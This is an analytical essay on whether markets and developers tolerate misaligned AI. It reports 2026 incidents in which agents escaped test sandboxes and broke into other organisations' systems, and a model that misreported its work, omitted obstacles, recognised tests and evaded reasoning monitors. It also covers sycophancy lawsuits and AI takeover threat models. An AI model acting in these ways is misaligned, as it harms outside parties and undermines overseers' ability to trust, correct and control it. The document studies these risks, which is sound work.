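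People in the trial who used the chatbot more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the researchers did not assign how much each person used it, so people who were already lonely may have talked to it more. The trial cannot show whether chatbots make people lonely, because everyone in it had one, or whether flattery does, because it did not compare a flattering version with a candid one.

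Several families have gone to court over much more serious harm. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She said he had become emotionally dependent on one of the chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of her claims to proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Character.AI and Google, which she had also sued, agreed in January 2026 to settle with her and families in several other states. They did not disclose the terms.

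OpenAI has faced similar claims about GPT-4o. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued in August 2025, alleging that the model had validated his most harmful thoughts. OpenAI denied causing his death and said he had misused ChatGPT. In November 2025, lawyers filed seven more lawsuits accusing the company of rushing GPT-4o to market despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If the plaintiffs can prove this, the model's sycophancy could cost OpenAI money.

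In November 2025, before it settled, Character.AI gave up part of its business by stopping users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. This was about three years after it opened to the public and a year after Garcia sued.

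## How AI developers and customers responded to unintended behaviour in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that *agents*, AI systems that use software tools to carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into other organisations' computers during some of the companies' tests. Nobody wanted this behaviour, whereas people may enjoy a flattering chatbot. The following months are a first, limited test of whether buyers punish or tolerate systems that act outside their instructions, and whether developers withhold such systems.

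### The incidents

During cybersecurity tests in July, several OpenAI models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model was mainly responsible, and the models were running with reduced safeguards. OpenAI described their actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

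The behaviour behind the attack had emerged more than two months earlier, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed or failed to act on several warning signs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI asked two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the attack, but limited their analysis to the events of 7 to 13 July. OpenAI therefore did not ask them to examine how it had handled the earlier warnings.

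OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic began to review its own test records, and on 30 July it disclosed that its Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems. A configuration error in an outside party's test environment had given the models internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds a fourth case, which the UK government's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. The institute had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a test, but the model took unauthorised actions.

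By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

### The pauses

OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training tasks for several weeks. When it announced that testing would resume, it also said it was moving 150 product engineers to security work, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

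On 20 September, another OpenAI research model, which was supposed to be offline during training, reached a public chatbot. Monitoring software raised an alert after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The company then stopped training its most capable models and using them with tools.

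This pause lasted 11 days. During it, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its defences, and the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

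The pauses show that a developer will stop valuable work for days or weeks after a visible failure. They provide little evidence of whether a developer would stop for longer, which would give competitors more time to get ahead.

### The model OpenAI withheld

On 28 September OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In tests, the model was more likely than its predecessor to deceive users about what it had done, and it sometimes went beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Astra was not the model involved in the 20 September incident.

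The same model was better than its predecessor at finishing difficult tasks, and Jain described the problem as a trade-off. Suppose a user asks an agent to complete a set of accounts and one file is missing. An agent that gives up easily is not much use, but a very persistent one might search folders the user never meant it to open. Training that rewards finished accounts could encourage such searches. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reported that OpenAI would investigate the cause and keep refining the underlying model.

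OpenAI gave up this launch before any customer had used the model. Customers still had good alternatives from OpenAI, however. On 29 September it released GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as nearly as capable as the existing GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. OpenAI could therefore withhold the faulty model and still have products to sell.

OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, only seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. The new model cost 20% less than GPT-6 Astra and, by OpenAI's own figures, did better on professional tasks. A manager at the legal software company Harvey said the new model completed more than three times as many tasks as GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó dos modelos nuevos para ChatGPT* (2026).

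GPT-6.2 Astra still had a milder-sounding version of one of the faults that had stopped GPT-6.1. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra in most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles, such as a missing file, when reporting on its work. OpenAI reduced these omissions by adding instructions to its programming tool. It also found that the model showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. OpenAI judged these faults acceptable for release with extra safeguards. Without comparable scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, outsiders cannot tell whether the new model was much better behaved or OpenAI had accepted more risk.

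### What customers and investors did

Anthropic's sales kept growing. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, 47% more than in the second quarter, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier (Moran, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, 2026). *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reported that more than half of the Fortune 500 had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over twelve months.

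OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing, so outsiders can see less of its accounts. News agencies' reports of its November fundraising rely on unnamed sources.

| Measure | Before | After | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's quarterly revenue | $11.5 billion (April to June) | $17.0 billion (July to September) | Company filing; the first figure follows from the 47% growth |
| Anthropic's quarterly operating result | $974 million profit | $567 million loss | Company filing |
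| Anthropic's valuation | About $2 trillion (early October) | About $1.5 trillion at the offer price, $2 trillion at the first trade (November) | First figure from unnamed investors; later ones from the share price, counting employees' options |
| OpenAI's valuation | $852 billion (March) | $1.25 trillion (November) | November figure from unnamed sources |
| OpenAI's fundraising | $30 billion or more sought, at $1.4 trillion | $11 billion raised, possibly rising to $20 billion | Unnamed sources |

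OpenAI's and Anthropic's expected valuations fell during the autumn, though not necessarily as punishment for the incidents. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value* attributes the cooler mood to worries about spending on data centres and new obstacles to building them after the US midterm elections. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion after the company showed investors some of its financial results. Neither company had publicly traded shares in July, so researchers cannot run an event study on the days when the incidents became public.

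Anthropic's share sale is the better evidence of what investors would accept, because its prospectus disclosed the risk. The company cited the cybersecurity incidents as an example of what can go wrong when AI acts on its own, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). It also warned that models could enter other people's systems against a user's intent, and that it could be sued for harm the models caused (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). Investors still paid $83 a share, above the planned range of $70 to $78, and the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November.

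That price shows that investors expected large profits despite the risk to the company, not that they thought the risk to other people was small. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge*, an analyst lists the ways an agent's failure could cost shareholders: liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. Harm that leads to none of these would not lower the share price.

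A few customers threatened to leave, but not over safety. After OpenAI said it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT on 23 December, one user announced that they would cancel their subscription because they considered the newer models worse, according to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026). One complaint does not show that many customers left.

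### Why rising revenue does not show acceptance

A company's total revenue can hide cancellations. If customers who supplied 5% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue had left over the incidents, and the rest had increased their spending by 55%, revenue would still have grown by 47%.

The products also improved, so a business that bought more from a developer after a security incident may have objected strongly to the incident but valued the better model more. To measure how strongly it objected, a researcher would need to know what the business would have spent on an equally capable model from a developer with no such record. That comparison is hard to find because the two leading developers had incidents within weeks of each other, so a customer who left OpenAI for Anthropic in August would not have avoided the problem.

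Most of the known incidents also occurred in tests, often with the usual safeguards turned off. A customer of an accounting firm that used Claude had little reason to expect the software to attack anyone. Buyers may have judged, perhaps correctly, that the version on sale was much safer, so their purchases do not show whether they would tolerate the same behaviour in ordinary use.

Anthropic's quarter-on-quarter sales growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter, as implied by first-half revenue of about $16.3 billion, to 47% in the third. The incidents became public early in the third quarter, but growth as fast as the second quarter's would probably have slowed anyway, and new models from competitors may have contributed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects growth to have picked up again in the fourth quarter. The slowdown and the continued growth are therefore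 both weak evidence about whether customers punished the company.

### Pressure from officials and courts

Some of the pressure on developers came from governments, which makes it harder to attribute their responses to the market. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Casar pointed out that the earliest break-in happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The office argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. In one of them, Mythos 5 reasoned that its next step would be a real attack if its environment were real, then concluded that it was still in a simulation.

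The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra and found it more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra was already on the market, and OpenAI kept selling it. A coalition of advocacy groups has sued Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

Although a letter, a test result and an undecided lawsuit are not penalties, the developers made their decisions knowing that penalties could follow. Their conduct therefore does not show what they would have done if customers alone had been watching.

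### Faults that also hurt the developer

The developers had reasons to act even if no customer left. The July attack damaged OpenAI's own systems. An agent that misreports its work is also less useful to the people who pay for it, and one that breaks into someone else's network exposes its developer to lawsuits. When the developers recognised such faults, they spent money and engineers' time on them and delayed some work.

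Developers were much worse at finding the faults. Anthropic started its review only after OpenAI's announcement, and later acknowledged that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for this behaviour, but says that the most worrying behaviour is still difficult to find before release. Developers can therefore still sell models with faults that they have every reason to fix.

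Delaying a release also costs revenue. If new models were responsible for all of Anthropic's growth of 47% a quarter, or about 14% a month, releasing each one a month later would leave monthly revenue about 12% lower, a loss of roughly $700 million at its third-quarter average. A company has less reason to accept that loss to fix a fault that customers cannot see. Customers will eventually notice that an agent failed to mention a missing file, but not that it behaves better when it recognises a test.

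On the day of the share sale, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to take "as long as is necessary" to train and release models, and to resist commercial pressure (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). The founders control 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot force them to hurry. But Mowshowitz takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

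Five months is too short to test that promise. No developer has yet had to withdraw a best-selling model that served its customers well but harmed outsiders, at a time when the developer had no good replacement ready. The public record also includes only incidents that companies or outside testers found and disclosed, so a developer that looked less carefully would appear safer.

Anthropic and OpenAI may face harder decisions about their unreleased models. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) relays an Axios report of 24 November, citing more than two dozen unnamed people, that some of these models at both companies are more capable than anything on sale and harder to control. Staff have discussed keeping future models inside the laboratories or stopping the training of more advanced ones. Anthropic has delayed one stage of training to strengthen security,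 and OpenAI says its safety requirements may delay releases, but neither has announced a general halt.

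## Designed exploitation compared with unintended AI goals

The argument that markets will reward misaligned AI still rests mainly on examples of older products, most of which exploited their users by design. Cigarette makers chose how much nicotine to deliver, and lenders chose how to sell their insurance. An AI system that pursues the wrong goals has a fault that nobody chose, which could make the comparison misleading.

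### When an analogy holds

An argument by analogy infers from some similarities between two things that they are alike in another respect. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid observed that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it reasonable to suppose that they might also have inhabitants. The similarities were real, but Reid could not show that any of them made the Earth habitable.

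According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Mary Hesse proposed two conditions for arguments by analogy. The similarities should be causally connected to the feature one wants to infer, and the two cases should not differ in anything essential to that connection.

Courts reason in much the same way. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer owed a duty of care to a woman who fell ill after drinking ginger beer from a bottle with a dead snail in it, because she had no chance to inspect the contents. Courts later applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. A lift is a very different product, but its passengers could not inspect it either. Courts did not apply the principle to a defective crane, because the workman it injured had been able to examine it and knew about the defects.

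The precedent argument therefore depends on why harmful products stayed on sale. If it was enough that buyers saw the benefits and not the harm, the history applies to any AI system whose buyers are in the same position. But the history may not apply to an AI fault that nobody profits from if harmful products stayed on sale only when the seller also profited from the harmful feature.

Some conclusions also require a closer match than others. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of articles that compare AI with nuclear weapons, points out that drawing a cautionary lesson requires less similarity than copying a policy. Cigarettes alone show that a product can sell well for decades and still be dangerous, but predicting that companies will sell misaligned AI requires a much closer match.

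### Five faults compared

The last column describes the kind of system that worries Carlsmith, one that can plan ahead and is "superficially attractive" to release. Some of the column's entries are therefore hypothetical.

| | Cigarettes | Payment protection insurance | Engagement-ranked feeds | Sycophantic chatbots | Goal-misaligned agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gains from the fault | Manufacturers | Lenders | Platforms | Developers, if flattery keeps users | Possibly nobody, though people gain from the agent's good work |
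| Who knows of it | Manufacturers, long before they admitted it | Lenders, then regulators | Platforms, in part | Developers, if they test for it | Perhaps only the agent |
| Who can remove it | Manufacturers | Lenders | Platforms | Developers, in part | Perhaps nobody yet |
| Delay before harm | Decades | Until a claim fails | Weeks to years | Minutes to months | Unknown |
| Who bears it | Smokers and people near them | Borrowers | Some users, and people left out | Users and people close to them | Users, outsiders or everybody |
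| Can the harm be reversed? | Partly, if the smoker quits in time | Mostly, with a refund | Partly | Often, but not after a suicide | Ordinary errors can; a takeover probably cannot |
| Can the product hide its fault? | Only as its makers designed it to | No, but sellers could | No | Not on purpose, though users may mistake flattery for fairness | Yes, if it can recognise a test |

The sharpest difference is in the last row. Ventilated cigarettes produced low readings on smoking machines because engineers had put holes in them. A capable AI system might behave well in tests and badly elsewhere without anyone planning it. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests. That is much less than hiding a goal, but a model would need to recognise tests in order to hide one.

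### Why sellers and buyers might remove the fault

A cigarette works as its maker intends, and Philip Morris would have lost customers if it had taken out the nicotine. But neither an accounting firm nor an AI developer earns more when an agent breaks into someone else's computer instead of checking invoices. A developer that finds such a fault has a strong incentive to remove it, and the security work that followed the 2026 incidents suggests that developers want to do so.

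Business customers are also harder to fool than smokers. They can try a system on their own data, hire specialists to attack it, write penalties into the contract and compare suppliers every year. Most smokers started as teenagers, and many could not stop. But expertise protects buyers only from harm they would suffer themselves. Shipyards and factories were experienced customers too, and they kept buying asbestos while their workers inhaled it.

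Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and economics, argues that companies usually give customers what they want and lose business to rivals when they do not. He expects customers and regulators to influence the values of AI systems more than developers' own ideals will. However, he assumes researchers have already solved the technical problem of giving an AI system the goals they intend. His argument is about the goals companies will choose, so it offers little reassurance about unintended ones. He also grants that a few very large developers may dominate the market, which would weaken the competition he relies on.

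Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote about unintended goals in 2023. He thought companies would struggle to sell a very capable system unless they could show convincingly that it was under control, so a reliable method of alignment would be extremely valuable. He doubted that anyone would allow a company to release a system with a 10% chance of destroying humanity. He expected much of the pressure to come from governments, journalists, employees and boards, and compared it with the pandemic in America, where hardly anyone seemed to be paying attention to the virus in February 2020 and the country was in lockdown a few weeks later.

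OpenAI's decisions to pause training and shelve a model in 2026 fit this prediction. But the pressure depends on what people believe about the system, as Aschenbrenner noted. If the true risk is 10% but the developer, its board and the regulator all think it is one in a million, they will release the system.

A formal model gives buyers another reason to resist. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, imagines firms that hand computing power to AI agents. Each agent divides it between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as making software pass its tests without making it work. The firm's owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the computing power. The agent chooses how much to divert, b, to maximise

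m(X) · Π(A − b) + f(b),

where A is the computing power it has, Π is the firm's profit and f(b) is the agent's score on the unauthorised task. X is the total that all agents divert, and m(X) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep, given the risk that this diversion causes a loss across the whole economy.

If we ignore that risk, m is 1. If another hour of computing would add 7 to profit when the agent works and 8 to its score when it cheats, the agent cheats. If agents at many firms do the same, firms have fewer hours of useful AI work to combine with human labour. They want fewer workers, wages fall, and cheap labour makes each remaining hour of useful AI work more profitable. Once such an hour adds more than 8 to profit, agents stop shifting computing power towards cheating. Pinter calls this "price discipline". It works only because the agents put some weight on their firms'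 profits, so it would not affect an agent that put weight only on its score.

Competition between developers might also help, even if none of them has aligned its model. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) shows that a user can sometimes do as well with many misaligned models as with one perfectly aligned model. It gives the example of a doctor who consults AI models from rival drug companies. Suppose three companies have one drug each, and each company's model rates its own drug 6 points too high and the other two drugs 3 points too low. For any drug, the errors of 6, −3 and −3 cancel, so a doctor who could average the three ratings would get an accurate rating.

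This works only if the errors differ. If all three models rate drugs 4 points too high compared with exercise, the average is still 4 points too high. Drug companies have conflicting interests, so some of their errors cancel. Developers who train similar models by similar methods may produce similar faults. In 2026 OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

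### Why the fault might stay on the market

A firm can keep selling a harmful product without profiting from the harm. Merck did not want Vioxx to cause heart attacks and gained nothing when it did, but it profited from selling the drug while it could still interpret the evidence in its own favour. It kept Vioxx on sale for about four years after the first large trial showed signs of the risk. Vioxx is a closer precedent for goal misalignment than cigarettes are, because the fault was unintended, no patient could detect it, and the seller stood to lose billions by confirming it.

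Buyers judge an AI system by its apparent performance. The AI researcher Andrew Critch described a future in which automated companies gradually stop serving people, and expected that large technology companies would always try hard to make their systems do what the companies want. Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replied that for many purposes people would be fairly happy with misaligned systems like those in Critch's story. The systems would appear to do a good job, satisfy the board and pass the best audits humans could understand. Companies might then lack a commercial incentive to make their systems aligned enough to be safe.

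A business may even introduce a fault through the instructions it gives a model. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) tested how eight AI models classified ambiguous safety signals in 3,600 trials. When the instructions included a vague statement about pursuing profit, the models classified signals as acceptable 6.8 percentage points more often. The increase was still 5.4 points when the instructions also warned about the consequences of missing a real danger. The change ranged from zero in some models to more than 20 points in others. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the risks and then gave grounds for dismissing them.

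The paper calls this an alignment failure rather than obedience, because an equally forceful instruction to put safety first had no effect. That comparison would be weaker evidence if the models were already too cautious to become much more so. Even so, a manager who writes an ordinary sentence about profit probably does not expect it to change how the software judges a safety report.

The delay before harm matters for AI as it did for older products. AI Impacts expects that in many scenarios the decisions that create an extinction risk would come at least decades before the catastrophe, and notes that people commonly care much less about strangers in the future than about themselves now. It gives the example of an AI system that mines coal aggressively. This suits a mining company in the short term, but the system could eventually mine to a destructive degree if it gained enough resources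 and control.

The longer the delay before a harm, the less it counts today. In the earlier example, a yearly discount factor of 0.9 made seven years of hidden cheating profitable. With the same factor, a loss of 100 counts as about 4 today if it is thirty years away, but 59 if it is five years away. Developers who expect very capable systems within a few years therefore have less excuse to ignore the harm than tobacco executives had in the 1950s.

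Much of the harm would also fall on outsiders. El and Zou argue that the public usually suffers the harm from misleading claims and disinformation, while the organisations using the models may pay only if a court finds them liable. A liable company can lose no more than its assets, which would cover only a tiny part of the damage from a catastrophe. Shareholders might suffer in such a disaster themselves, which should make them more careful, but only if they believe it could happen.

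Competition makes restraint harder to sustain. In Critch's story, company boards at first meet regularly with their automated chief executives to make sure the systems still do what the boards want. The meetings slow the companies down, so the boards hold fewer of them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement.

Competition also makes it more likely that someone will release a dangerous system by mistake. Suppose five developers each build a dangerous system, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases its system is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. If all five rely on the same flawed test, the chance is closer to 20%, but a mistake would then put all five systems on the market together.

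Pinter's model combines several of these problems. Suppose price discipline has raised the value of an hour's useful work to 10, against 8 for cheating, but the agents' cheating might also cause a common loss that destroys 60% of firms' income. At a 5% risk of that loss, an agent can expect firms to keep 97% of their income, so useful work counts as 9.7 and the agent keeps working. At a 50% risk, useful work counts as only 7. Cheating still counts as 8, because a loss to the firm does not reduce the agent's test score, so the agent cheats. Agents that cheat because they expect a high risk help to create that risk, so the same economy can end up with either a little cheating or a lot.

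Each firm's owner ignores the risk that the firm's agents create for others. In the model, all firms can therefore benefit by agreeing to shift a little of their spending from computing power to checking what their agents do. Adding checks without cutting computing power doesn't always help, because it raises wages and makes useful AI work less profitable.

Pinter had no data on real diversion, so he asked four commercial AI models for plausible figures, three times each. Their central guesses implied that agents would divert between 1% and 7% of computing power, and that the yearly chance of a common loss would be between 0.1% and 1.3%. Two of their 36 scenarios implied chances of about 68% and 83%. Because these figures are language models' guesses about a simplified economy, they illustrate Pinter's model but aren't evidence for it. His model also leaves out customers' ability to switch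 AI developers, and assumes that people keep control of whatever survives the loss.

### Recommender systems as an intermediate case

A *recommender system* is software that chooses which posts, videos or products to show someone, such as the software that ranks a social media feed. Like a cigarette maker, a platform that ranks by engagement profits from a deliberate design choice. But the harm can also be unintended, as with a misaligned agent. Nobody at Facebook asked for more hostile politics when the company changed its ranking in 2018. The company optimised a measure that only partly matched its stated aim, which is also one way an AI system could acquire the wrong goal.

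Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this kind of misalignment as "functional, not intended", because the system does what its designers asked but they asked for the wrong thing. She attributes it to three mechanisms. People's quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than their considered judgements, so a system that learns from clicks mostly learns the reactions. The ranking then affects what people click next, and those clicks become the data for the next ranking. Across millions of users, these loops can produce effects that nobody intended, such as hostility between political groups.

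MusicLab, an experiment by Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), illustrates the loop with a much simpler ranking. Participants listened to songs by unknown artists, listed in order of previous downloads. Songs that happened to get early downloads moved up the list, where more people noticed them. When the researchers ran the experiment in separate groups, different songs became hits. Lerman says quality was a poor guide to popularity, although the researchers found that the best songs rarely did badly.

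Lerman also explains why some popular remedies would not work. Collecting more data about clicks does not help if clicks are the wrong measure, and predicting them more accurately may make the harm worse. Publishing the ranking formula does not protect users from its effects. The point about accuracy also applies to AI agents, because making an agent better at pursuing its goal does not correct the goal.

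Her account of the harm is less well supported. She acknowledges that researchers still debate whether social media causes poor mental health. The 2020 chronological-feed experiment found no measurable change in political attitudes, which makes large effects on individual users less likely, but it could not test her third mechanism.

An engagement-ranked feed has no plan to preserve its way of ranking and no means of resisting a change, so it lacks the features that make a misaligned agent most worrying. When Facebook reduced the weight on angry reactions to zero, the feed ranked posts by the new weights. Feeds can show how long a company keeps using a harmful metric, but they provide no evidence about a system that works against correction.

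In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon consider three possible reasons why companies have not already built feeds that serve users better. Such feeds may not be worth much money, they may be too hard to build, or the necessary research may benefit every company, so no single company wants to pay for it. They favour the last two explanations and expect companies to invest heavily once somebody proves that better feeds are practical and profitable. They put the chance that their model is badly wrong at about 30%, and later added that the evidence of concrete harm from recommenders was quite weak.

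The continued use of engagement ranking gives some support to the first explanation, which they rejected. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations, considers a similar objection, that consumers and voters have already entrenched media that maximise engagement, despite the harm, and could push AI the same way. It replies that flattery, loss of trust and other harms could eventually create pressure for something better. This has happened to some extent with feeds, but much of the pressure came from courts and took years.

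Fixing feeds could also lead people to trust other AI systems too much. Vendrov and Nixon warn that if feeds became helpful and trustworthy, people might hand more decisions to AI in general. If the methods that fixed the feeds then stopped working on more capable systems, the overall danger could increase.

### From known harm to hidden harm

Some versions of the precedent argument go further. Smokers kept buying cigarettes after they learned that smoking kills. Buyers have even less reason to abandon a product whose harm is hidden, so we have even more reason to expect them to keep paying for an AI system with hidden faults.

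Buyers don't avoid a danger they have never heard of, and cigarettes add almost no evidence for this, because it would be true however smokers responded to a known danger. Cigarettes are relevant only to whether an AI product would keep selling after its fault came to light. Cigarettes kept selling partly because smokers were addicted and had no good substitute. An accounting firm that has dismissed most of its accountants may also find it hard to stop using its AI software, though not because of addiction.

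The inference from these products to AI is weaker as a claim about sellers. Tobacco companies knew about the harm and kept the feature that caused it because the feature sold cigarettes. An AI developer that would remove any fault it found may still sell a faulty system for years because it has not looked hard enough or does not know how to look. Better tests might do a lot to prevent this, but a law that punishes deliberate exploitation would do little.

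A takeover, in which AI systems gain enough power that people can no longer overrule them, breaks the inference at other points as well.

| Step | Ordinary harm to users | Takeover by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers pay for the performance they can see | Holds | Holds |
| Buyers stay while the fault is hidden | Holds | Holds |
| The seller profits from the harm itself | Often holds for designed exploitation, seldom for unintended faults | Fails, since the seller loses control too |
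| The seller profits from releasing early or checking less | Often holds | Holds if the seller thinks the risk is small |
| Harm appears while people can still respond | Usually holds, sometimes after decades | May fail |
| Courts or regulators can then stop the product and make the seller pay | Often holds | Fails |
| Past cases show how likely the outcome is | Roughly, at best | Fails, since there are none |

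British courts could make banks refund payment protection insurance because the banks had to obey them. The Alignment Newsletter, summarising Carlsmith's report, notes that correcting misaligned AI systems after release seems to require people to have at least as much power as the systems do. A correction that works on today's systems must keep working as they become more capable. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described how people might gradually lose the ability to correct AI systems. Once the systems did almost all the world's work, people would have no alternative to them, and the systems could prevent people from reversing the change.

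The failure of these steps would make a takeover worse than any of the precedents, but it does not make one more likely. Cigarettes and insurance policies did not act to keep themselves on the market, so their history cannot show how often an AI system would attempt a takeover or succeed. Estimates have to come from studying AI systems themselves, for example through experiments on whether training produces hidden goals and whether tests can reveal them.

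One can also reason in the opposite direction. Developers stopped profitable work in 2026 over break-ins that did limited damage, so they should be even more willing to stop for a fault that could kill their own staff and customers. This argument has the same weakness, because the break-ins were visible and the worse fault might not be. In that case, a developer would have to stop because of an ambiguous test result, as Merck could have done in 2000.
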